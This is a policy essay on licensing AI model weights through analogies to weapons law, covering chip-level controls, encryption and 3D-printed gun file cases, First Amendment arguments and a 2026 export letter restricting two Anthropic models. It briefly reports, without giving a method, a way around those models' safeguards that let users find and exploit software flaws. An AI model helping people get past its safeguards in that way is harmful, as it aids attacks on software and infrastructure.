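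The extra circuitry would probably take up little of the chip. One design would spread 10,000 locks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. FlexHEG's single guard processor would be easier to protect physically, but anyone who broke it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

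Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware controls, and four more years before enough chips have them. A program that started now would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, since hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari's proposed standard is that tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof against a government.

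Chip buyers also object that whoever can restrict a chip remotely has power over its owner. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that it had built any. A foreign hospital or army could reasonably worry that the US government would switch off its computers in a dispute. Putting several countries in charge of the rules, as Gomes suggests, might reassure some of these buyers. Others would buy Chinese chips instead, leaving the United States able to control fewer chips.

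## Weapons rules applied to computer files

Chip controls can't stop someone who already has a model's weights and a single server to run them on. To stop that person, a government would have to control the weights file itself. The United States has tried to control two other kinds of file: encryption software in the 1990s and designs for 3D-printed guns since 2013. In both cases it began by using arms export laws, but the files still spread.

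### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 strong encryption software was on the State Department's munitions list, along with tanks and missiles, and Americans needed a license to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal agents began a criminal investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging anyone, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

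The rules covered files but not books. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer named Phil Karn that a textbook containing encryption code needed no export license but a floppy disk with the same code did. PGP's supporters used this distinction to export a later version of the program. They printed its code as a set of books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned some 6,000 pages back into a working program. Nobody could do this with a large AI model, because at 1,000 numbers to a page, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters would fill 500 million pages.

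Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department refused to let him publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, either as code or in an academic paper. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the dispute ended before the rehearing, so the best-known authority for the slogan "code is speech" has no legal force.

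Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption code online to teach students how computers work, won a ruling that still stands. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court left the export rules in place and told the trial judge to review them under "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than that purpose requires. A year later, in *Corley*, the Second Circuit applied the same test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech when programmers shared it, but upheld the ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the code could do.

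The government was already loosening its controls on encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and in January 2000 Commerce began letting people post open source code if they notified the government. The lawsuits helped, but business pressure probably mattered more. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies had to sell weakened versions abroad, where researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. Fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weakened export-grade keys.

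A license requirement for open weights would face the same commercial pressure, since customers could turn to Chinese models. But the case for keeping it would be stronger in one respect than the case for keeping encryption controls. Encryption mostly protects its users, so its spread made the internet safer, while a model that helps with biological weapons has no such benefit to offset the harm.

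### The order to Defense Distributed

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make gun control technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 the company posted the plans for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printed plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered it to take the files down. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026) explains that the department treated posting technical data where foreigners could read it as exporting it without approval. Defense Distributed complied, then sued in 2015.

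The Fifth Circuit ruled in September 2016 that the files should stay offline while the case continued, because the company could still post them later if it won, but files already posted could never be recalled. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech, so Popular Science's headline, "3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules", overstated the ruling. The dissenting judge thought the majority had avoided the main issue. In the dissent's view, officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, without meaningful court review, and had justified this by little more than citing national security.

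The majority's argument about permanence applies to open weights at least as well as to gun files. But it depends on the information still being worth keeping secret. People had downloaded the company's files hundreds of thousands of times before the 2013 order, and other websites were still offering them in 2016, according to The Washington Times (2016). The order against one publisher could do little about copies others already had.

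In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let the company distribute its files to Americans. A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free-speech grounds. States sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked new postings at the end of July. The company switched to mailing the files on USB drives.

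| Period | Restriction on the company | How people could get the files |
|---|---|---|
| Until May 2013 | None specific to the files | Free download from the company |
| May 2013 to July 2018 | State Department order | Other websites |
| A few days in July 2018 | None, after the settlement | Free download from the company |
| August to November 2018 | Court order against posting | USB drives by mail, other websites |
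| Since 2020 | Export rules and state laws | Screened download from the company, other websites |

In 2020 the administration moved most ordinary guns, and the files for making them, to the Commerce Department's export rules. Another federal judge in Seattle blocked the change for the files, but an appeals court lifted that order in 2021. Commerce generally doesn't control information that anyone can read, which is why the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. But it made an exception for guns, and people need a license to post a file online if a 3D printer or milling machine can use it as is to make a gun, or its frame or receiver.

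The Commerce rule is the nearest federal precedent for licensing the release of weights. It covers a file only if a machine can use it directly, so it does not cover articles or drawings. Weights would easily meet a similar test because software can load and run them as they are. But such a license might not accomplish anything. While American officials and judges argued over one Texas company, anonymous designers abroad released plans for guns more capable than the Liberator.

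### New Jersey's law and the test for functional code

In November 2018, New Jersey passed its own law, which makes it a crime to send a person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is licensed or registered as a manufacturer. Offenders normally face five to ten years in prison. The law is in effect a transfer control on a file, and it has worked on Defense Distributed, the company that prompted it. The company now screens visitors to its website and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey, as well as everyone outside the United States. The state has much less power over an anonymous person who posts the same files.

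The company also challenged the law and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that some code is speech but that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use is not. Krause objected to *Junger*'s comparison of code with music because a written score can't by itself make a machine do anything. A closer comparison is an aeronautical chart, which courts treat as a tool even though it conveys information. To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a judge should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

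The court never applied this test to the gun files. The company's complaint listed various file formats, including plain text files about gun laws, without explaining which ones a printer could use or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined. So 13 years after the State Department's order, no federal appeals court has decided whether the files for the Liberator are speech.

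The panel rejected the company's argument that the words "may be used" were too vague. The law covers a narrow class of digital models, and whether one of them can program a printer to make a gun part is a question of fact that a jury can answer. Six months later, Judge O'Connor found ATF's test for "readily" converted gun parts unconstitutionally vague. The two rulings can be reconciled because it is easier to say whether a file works than how much effort is too much for a conversion to count as "readily" done. A law could clearly define what counts as a file of AI weights, but defining which files are dangerous would be harder.

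Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers' filing, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), argues that the Third Circuit considers the function of code at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, a judge first accepts that code is speech and then asks whether its function justifies the restriction. Under the new test, a judge may never reach that second step. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the justices asked for a reply, which the state filed on November 25. The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

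In late February a federal judge in Florida also adopted the test, in a case brought by CTRLPew, a Florida company whose website links to guides and design files for guns. California had sued the company that month under its own law, and CTRLPew responded that its files "are expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The Florida judge refused to give the company temporary protection because it had not supplied enough facts to apply the test. CTRLPew also objects that California is penalizing a Floridian for putting information on the open internet years before the law took effect. State laws on model weights would raise the same problem, since a developer can't easily publish a file online while keeping it out of one state.

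### Printers that refuse to make guns

New York has tried to regulate the machine instead of the file, with a law intended to make 3D printers block guns. In *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, an article for the 3D-printing site All3DP, Schwaar (2026) says O'Connor's ruling raises new constitutional questions for states that try this. However, a rule for printers would burden speech less than a ban on sharing the file, because people could still publish, read and discuss the design.

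Counterfeiting offers a successful precedent. Many color copiers and image-editing programs won't reproduce banknotes, because central banks print a special pattern on the notes for software to recognize. Gun parts have no such pattern, and the instructions sent to a 3D printer need not identify the finished object. They are a long list of movements, such as where to move the nozzle and how much plastic to release. To block guns, software would have to work out the shape from those movements and compare it with a catalog of known parts.

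It is hard to make 3D printers block gun parts reliably. A gun contains tubes, springs and brackets that resemble parts of other machines, so a strict filter would also block plumbing fittings, while a loose one would miss altered gun designs. The small processor in a cheap printer may not be able to compare files with known gun designs. A remote server could, but the company running it would then see everything its customers printed, including unreleased products. Many printers also run open-source software that their owners can replace, and millions of older machines have no filter.

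On-chip controls for AI would share some of these problems, and a forbidden model would probably be even harder to recognize than a gun part. A gun part has to keep roughly the right shape to work, but fine-tuning can change every number in a model while leaving it just as useful. A chip could more easily check for an approved digital signature and refuse to run models without one. An equivalent printer would make only approved objects, and few buyers would accept that.

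### Whether weights express anything

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), an essay by a law professor at the University of Minnesota, bases its argument mainly on the claim that nobody reads weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert can't tell what the resulting list of numbers means by looking at it. Programmers therefore use weights to make a computer do something, not to explain ideas to each other as Bernstein did with source code.

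Weights contain information, and experts can study them with special tools. Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make them speech, using an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover everything, since every object conveys information about itself.

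In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield used this argument to defend SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They added that a model's answers aren't its developer's speech either, since the developer didn't write them and may disagree with them. A state could therefore restrict a model for what it does, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They compared such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A law forbidding AI models to criticize the government would still be unconstitutional, and so would a licensing scheme in which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

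Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that laws aimed at these models should face strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, treats a language model as a compilation of human writing. People choose what goes into the training data and how much weight to give it, much as an editor chooses articles, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that curating other people's speech is expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ sharply from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read a model's numbers, because they can't read the etched surface of a CD either.

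The comparison with a CD is weak. A CD player plays back a recorded song, while a language model mostly produces new text, and nobody can decode its weights into the books it was trained on. Paradis acknowledges that a model transforms its data far more than a recording does, but sees no reason in existing law for this to matter. The argument about editorial choice is better. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends it to developers' choices about training goals and safeguards, and adds that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers whatever their source.

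If courts accept the editorial argument, how a license is written will matter a great deal. Filtering the training data is among the most durable safeguards for open weights, at least against biological weapons, but a law that told developers which texts to leave out would interfere directly with what Paradis wants to protect. The law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it limited what the finished model could do and let developers decide how to meet that limit.

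The civil-liberties group EFF, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, has made a similar case against export controls on language models. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks the Court's existing decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

### How far the gun-file rulings reach

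The Third Circuit's five questions give different answers for encryption code, gun files and weights.

| Question | Bernstein's source code | File for a printed gun part | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Text that people can read | Geometry that software can display, or printer commands | Billions of numbers |
| How do people use it? | They study it, test it and run it | They view it, change it and print it | They run it, fine-tune it and sometimes study it |
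| Who is communicating with whom? | One cryptographer with another | A designer with other people, or with a printer | Mostly a developer with a computer |
| What is it for? | Explaining a method and encrypting messages | Showing a design and making a part | Answering questions and doing tasks |
| What does it communicate? | An algorithm | The shape of the part | Nothing a person can read directly |

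On most of these questions, model weights look less like speech than gun files do. A person can open a gun design file, see the part on a screen and learn something about it, but no one can do that with raw weights. If judges decide that printable gun files are purely functional, they will find it hard to treat weights differently based on the files alone.

On the fourth question, weights have a better claim than gun files, because a language model is used largely to produce language, while a gun file is used to produce a gun. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game on the grounds that its object code isn't speech. Rozenshtein replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That was a good answer in 2024, but it gets weaker if the government also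 restricts hosted access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, because the government then can't defend restricting the weights by saying that people can use the hosted model.

The result could also depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university's release of a small model with a paper, so that other researchers can check its findings, seems closer to Bernstein's case than a company's release of a product to millions of customers does. Under a test based on context, the First Amendment might cover the university's release but not the company's, even if the two files were nearly identical. An agency would then have trouble predicting which of its decisions a court would accept.

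Court rulings are also harder to predict because binding precedent varies by region. The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, and *Junger* binds those in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The biggest American AI developers are in California, where the *Bernstein* opinion is not binding because it was withdrawn.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for a carefully written law. *Corley* treated code as speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted the code's function. Under intermediate scrutiny, courts would probably treat weights that give real help with biological weapons the same way. The government might find it harder to show that its restriction helps. A judge could reasonably ask what an American license achieves if the same files, or equally capable ones, are free to download from a site in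 China. The government's answer would be strongest for an unreleased model more dangerous than anything already public.

### Safeguards in a licensing law

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. This is sensible because a court could decide years later that weights are speech. A licensing system without those protections could then be struck down, and developers could lawfully publish the weights it had restricted.

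The basic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors before showing them, and Ronald Freedman, a theater owner, showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could review films in advance only if the board decided quickly and, when it wanted to stop a film, went to court and proved that the law didn't protect the film.

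Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this line of cases to AI. They think courts would probably let the government require approval before a model is released, even if models are speech, provided the law has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The weapons licenses described earlier do not consistently meet these conditions. Two of their timing rules would be unacceptable for a license to speak: ATF has no deadline for deciding on a machine-gun transfer, and an explosives applicant still has no permit if the agency misses its 90-day deadline.

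The background check on ordinary guns offers the closest model for timing, since a dealer may complete a sale if the government hasn't responded after three business days. But automatic approval would be dangerous for model weights, because an overworked office could miss the deadline and release a file that nobody can recall. A better rule might give the agency, for example, 60 days and require it to ask a judge for more time. The judge could weigh the permanent harm of a mistaken release against the temporary harm of waiting, as the Fifth Circuit did for the gun files. Repeated extensions would eventually amount to a ban, so the law would also need a final deadline.

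Clear standards are hard to set when the government wants to keep its tests secret, as it does with the hacking tests under the June 2026 order. It could publish the abilities it tests for and the level it considers too dangerous, keep the test questions confidential, and let a judge see them. If the standard were only an official's opinion about national security, it would repeat the problem that troubled the dissenting judge in the Fifth Circuit.

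If weapons rules applied to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas most safety proposals would make the developer prove that it is safe. This difference would decide close cases, and there could be many, because it is hard to measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government could not prove that a model is dangerous without examining it, so the law would have to require developers to submit models for testing before release.

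A license for weights would not restrict published research. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic papers on AI, and they think a law classifying research as secret would survive only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper explaining a new training method, or a cheaper way to undo a model's safeguards, is much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish than a file of weights. So the government might be able to license a dangerous model but not a description of how to make one, and as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to follow that description.

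## Legal authority and political durability

A licensing law can survive a free-speech challenge and still fail because Congress lacked the power to pass it or because the government stops enforcing it. In 2026, both happened to part of the National Firearms Act (NFA), 92 years after the act became law. American controls on AI models have changed faster. In June, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the requirement 18 days later.

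### The tax behind the registry

In 1934 the Supreme Court read Congress's power over interstate commerce narrowly, so a federal law on gun sales within a state might have been struck down. A tax was legally safer, so Congress wrote the NFA as a tax law and treated registration and advance approval as ways to make sure people paid the $200 tax. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1937.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to remove silencers and short-barreled guns from the NFA. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills effectively need 60 votes, but every provision has to concern the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that repealing the registration rules did not meet this requirement, so Congress left them in the statute and instead cut the tax on these items to zero, which did meet it. The bill passed the Senate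 by 51 votes to 50.

Gun-rights groups and silencer companies sued on July 4, 2025, the day President Trump signed the bill. Fifteen states joined them. They argued that rules for collecting a tax can't remain in force after the tax ends, and Judge James Wesley Hendrix agreed on August 5, 2026, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas).

The Justice Department had argued that the rules might also support the tax of $500 or $1,000 a year that businesses still pay to make, import or sell NFA weapons. ATF said it used people's applications to catch unlicensed dealers who weren't paying. Hendrix found the connection too weak. In 2025 ATF turned down 691 applications over problems with the business tax, while nearly 2.2 million NFA weapons changed hands, a rate of 0.03%. Hendrix also used the plaintiffs' example that, if the government were right,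 a $1 tax on grocers would let it demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted broccoli.

The department also argued that Congress could require registration under its power over interstate commerce, the basis of the Gun Control Act of 1968. Hendrix answered that Congress had never used that power for these rules, which apply to silencers made at home as well as those shipped across the country. In Hendrix's view, a court can't uphold a law under a power that Congress didn't invoke.

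This is the most doubtful part of the ruling. Hendrix acknowledged that a law's validity doesn't depend on Congress naming the right power. In 1994 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Hendrix, said that the commerce power could support the NFA, but Hendrix treated that statement as a passing remark that conflicted with older decisions. Companies sell silencers nationwide, so a higher court could easily have disagreed.

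A health care case provides a loose precedent. After Congress cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero, the Fifth Circuit held in 2019 that the insurance requirement was no longer a valid tax. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2021 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether a tax set at zero still counts as a tax.

Under Hendrix's reasoning, Congress could repair the law with a small tax. The tax would have to raise some revenue, but the ruling doesn't require it to be large, so even $1 per silencer might be enough.

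Politicians who had supported the tax cut welcomed the ruling. Rep. Jason Smith's *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment* (2026) says it happened "all because we got rid of the tax used to justify those requirements". In a letter published by Sen. Daines (2026), members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal and said that the ruling matched what Congress had intended. That reading is generous, since the bill left every registration rule in place. A repeal that would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate happened through 51 votes for the tax cut, a ruling by one district judge and a decision not to appeal.

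### ATF stops enforcing the rules

The ruling at first protected only the plaintiffs, their members, and customers when they dealt with a plaintiff or a member business, because in 2025 the Supreme Court had limited judges' power to issue nationwide orders. Hendrix gave the Justice Department a week to ask for a delay, but it did not ask for one. *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article for the gun-control group Everytown, reports that companies then began selling unregistered silencers for the first time since 1934.

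The department also declined to appeal. Solicitor General D. John Sauer announced the decision in a letter filed on October 1, according to Krebs (2026), in *Not Seeking 'Revenge,' DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales Go Unchallenged*.

On October 9 ATF stopped enforcing the rules for everyone. ATF (2026) described this as a policy decision by Attorney General Todd Blanche, based on the Justice Department's discretion over which laws to enforce. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, called a nationwide policy the "best and fairest thing to do" because the alternative was a confusing patchwork, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026).

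Registration continues for residents of about 15 states whose laws require the federal process. Machine guns and "destructive devices", such as grenades, still need ATF approval everywhere and carry the $200 tax. Anyone who buys a silencer from a licensed dealer has to pass the same background check as the buyer of an ordinary rifle. But Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"*, points out that private owners can now sell items such as silencers to each other without a check in states that don't require one for private sales.

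A court order protects the plaintiffs, while everyone else has only ATF's promise not to enforce the law. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026) quotes ATF's warning that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court overturned the ruling or the department changed its position. Unregistered silencers would then be contraband, and their owners generally couldn't register them. A court might excuse someone who had relied on ATF's announcement, but the penalty for having an unregistered weapon is up to ten years in prison. ATF still accepts registrations from people who want to avoid this risk.

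Gun Owners of America, one of the plaintiffs, called the ruling "one of the greatest Second Amendment victories in the last 100 years" (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). Gun-rights activists have long complained about the forms, fingerprinting and wait for equipment they regard as ordinary. A lawyer for Everytown called the ruling "the antithesis of public safety". Everytown expects more people to make their own untraceable silencers, as well as short rifles and shotguns that fit under a coat.

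Everytown also cites the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, with a silenced gun. That case is weak evidence for registration, because police said the suspect had a 3D-printed silencer, which the rules had not prevented. The group's argument about buyers is stronger, because the earlier period with few prosecutions over silencers was one in which every lawful buyer had gone through the approval process. About 6.9 million silencers are now registered. Crime data from the next few years should show more clearly how much the approval process mattered.

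State officials had already objected in September to an earlier ATF proposal to loosen the NFA rules. In a letter from several states, the California Attorney General (2026) argued that the states relied on the federal safeguards to trace guns and investigate trafficking, and would have to pay for the consequences of losing them.

### Challenges to the machine-gun ban

The ban on new civilian machine guns is separate from the NFA. Congress passed it in 1986 under its power over interstate commerce, but the ban's text doesn't mention commerce. That omission matters more in *Temple Gun Club*, the Texas case against the ban, because the plaintiffs want to convert their own guns without selling anything or crossing a state line.

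In November, the Fifth Circuit voted 9 to 8 against sending the case straight to all its judges. The vote did not follow party lines, and it settled only that a three-judge panel would decide the case first. The panel must follow the court's earlier decisions upholding the ban, and the full court could still take up the case afterwards.

Judge Andrew Oldham, who dissented, noted that the full court had already agreed to reconsider the federal ban on gun possession by felons. That law mentions commerce and the machine-gun ban does not, so the machine-gun ban should be easier to attack. Oldham also thought it strange to settle the question in the case of a convicted heroin dealer when law-abiding enthusiasts were waiting. Some of the eight judges may just have wanted to consider the two laws together, so their votes don't mean that all eight would strike down the machine-gun ban.

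The machine gun ban has done better against Second Amendment challenges. In September, in *United States v. Berger*, the Third Circuit upheld the convictions of Joseph Berger, a Pennsylvania man in whose home federal agents had found 13 automatic weapons and a dozen silencers. Bibas (2026) wrote for the court that governments may ban weapons that people commonly use mainly for crime, and that machine guns qualify. The opinion also upheld the registration of silencers as a "minimal, objective hoop".

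Within four weeks, one court held that the government couldn't enforce the silencer registration requirement and another upheld a conviction under it. The rulings are compatible because Bibas considered whether registration violated the right to bear arms, in a case from before the tax cut, while Hendrix considered whether Congress had the power to require it and didn't reach the Second Amendment.

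If the machine-gun ban fell, the 1934 rules would still apply, because machine guns still carry the $200 tax. Buyers would still need ATF's approval, but ATF would probably have to start registering new civilian machine guns, and the price of those already registered would collapse. Registration would then be the main federal control on machine guns, and by Hendrix's reasoning Congress could undo it by cutting that tax too.

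Dealer licensing also faces legal challenges. In September, the Fifth Circuit struck down the federal ban on direct handgun sales across state lines in *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (Smith, 2026). Two months later, in *United States v. Deare* (2026), the same court heard the appeal of a man sentenced to 97 months for conspiring to deal in guns without a license and making false statements in dealers' records. It held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales, which the government had conceded, and sent the case back to the trial court. The government can still win, but in the Fifth Circuit it must now show that dealer licensing, on which the background check and the tracing system both depend, fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

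### Limits set through ATF's budget

Congress can also weaken a licensing law without amending it, by forbidding the agency to spend money on particular tasks. The ban on centralizing gun dealers' records began this way. Since the early 2000s, Congress has used spending bills to stop ATF from requiring gun dealers to count their stock every year, as explosives businesses must. Another restriction keeps detailed trace data from researchers and from people suing the gun industry, which helps explain why the best-known figures showing that a few dealers account for most traced guns still date from 1998.

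Congress can use spending limits to block a right as well as a restriction. Federal law lets people who have lost their gun rights apply to have them restored. In 1992 Congress barred ATF from spending money on applications from individuals, and ATF stopped deciding them. Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer convicted in Mexico of bringing in ammunition, asked a court to decide instead. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in 2002 because ATF hadn't considered his application and so hadn't denied it.

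The process for restoring gun rights stayed closed to individuals for more than 30 years. In 2025 the Justice Department got around the spending ban by taking the job away from ATF, and in August 2026 it published a final rule for restoring those rights to people with felony convictions. According to Diaz, the rule has exceptions for some crimes, such as domestic violence.

ATF has also lost staff. The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* reports that the agency had 135 fewer inspectors in fiscal 2025 than the year before and visited 1,224 fewer gun dealers, a drop of about 13%. Dealers had the same legal duties but less reason to expect an inspection.

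Congress could restrict an AI licensing office in the same way. One sentence in a spending bill could stop the National Security Agency from testing models, and few voters would notice.

### The June letter to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic under export law.

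Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under it, Anthropic needed a license before it could give access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

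Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so the export rule led it to shut off both models for everyone, including American customers.

Companies call this an is-informed letter, because the department informs one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip makers from selling to particular buyers in China. The department doesn't publish the letters, which often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic named no particular buyer and covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

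On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, the version for the general public, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the department's main concern was who could use the models. The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

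OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for later releases. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a competitor had just lost two products for two weeks.

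### Why hosted access may not be an export

Foreign customers typed questions and received answers, but Anthropic did not send the model weights abroad. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long held that this kind of access to cloud software is not an export. The department said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website and which companies have relied on.

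The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging" technologies essential to national security. The act lists a letter to a company as an example of such a control, which helps the government's case. But officials are also supposed to identify these technologies through a process that includes public comment. The Commerce Department asked for comments on AI and many other technologies in 2018, but it is doubtful that this was enough to cover particular models eight years later.

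The other ground is a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the regulation concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter also covered ordinary people in other countries, such as Canada.

Calling the model itself a controlled technology raises a further problem. Under the export rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as instructions for building a missile. The letter did not identify any item for which Mythos or Fable was needed. The department could have avoided this problem by controlling the weights, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did, but that would not have stopped anyone from using the models through Anthropic's website.

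The most obvious reply is that export law exists to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, and a hosted model can deliver the capability without anyone exporting the model file. This is persuasive as policy but much less persuasive as a reading of the existing law, given what the department had told companies for years.

### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in June. It argued, among other things, that the letter exceeded the department's legal authority. The department lifted the controls before any court had decided that question, so the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. If that argument succeeds, the department could send a similar letter to another company without a court having ruled on the first.

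Unlike the silencer companies, Legion can't sue under the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from it. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't win merely by showing that a decision was unreasonable. The ordinary appeal within the department goes to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), who reports to the secretary who signed the letter.

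Mayer Brown takes the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, as a sign that Congress thinks BIS currently lacks authority over remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt. The bill also would not settle whether an AI model is a controlled item.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a license. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them, and developers that don't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

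### Speed, secrecy and favoritism

The best argument for the June letter is its speed. Anthropic released the two models on June 9, and the controls came three days later. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress took more than 12 years to pass a law on fertilizer sales. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals and power companies, waiting for a public comment period would have been reckless. Publishing the details could also have shown attackers how to get around the safeguards.

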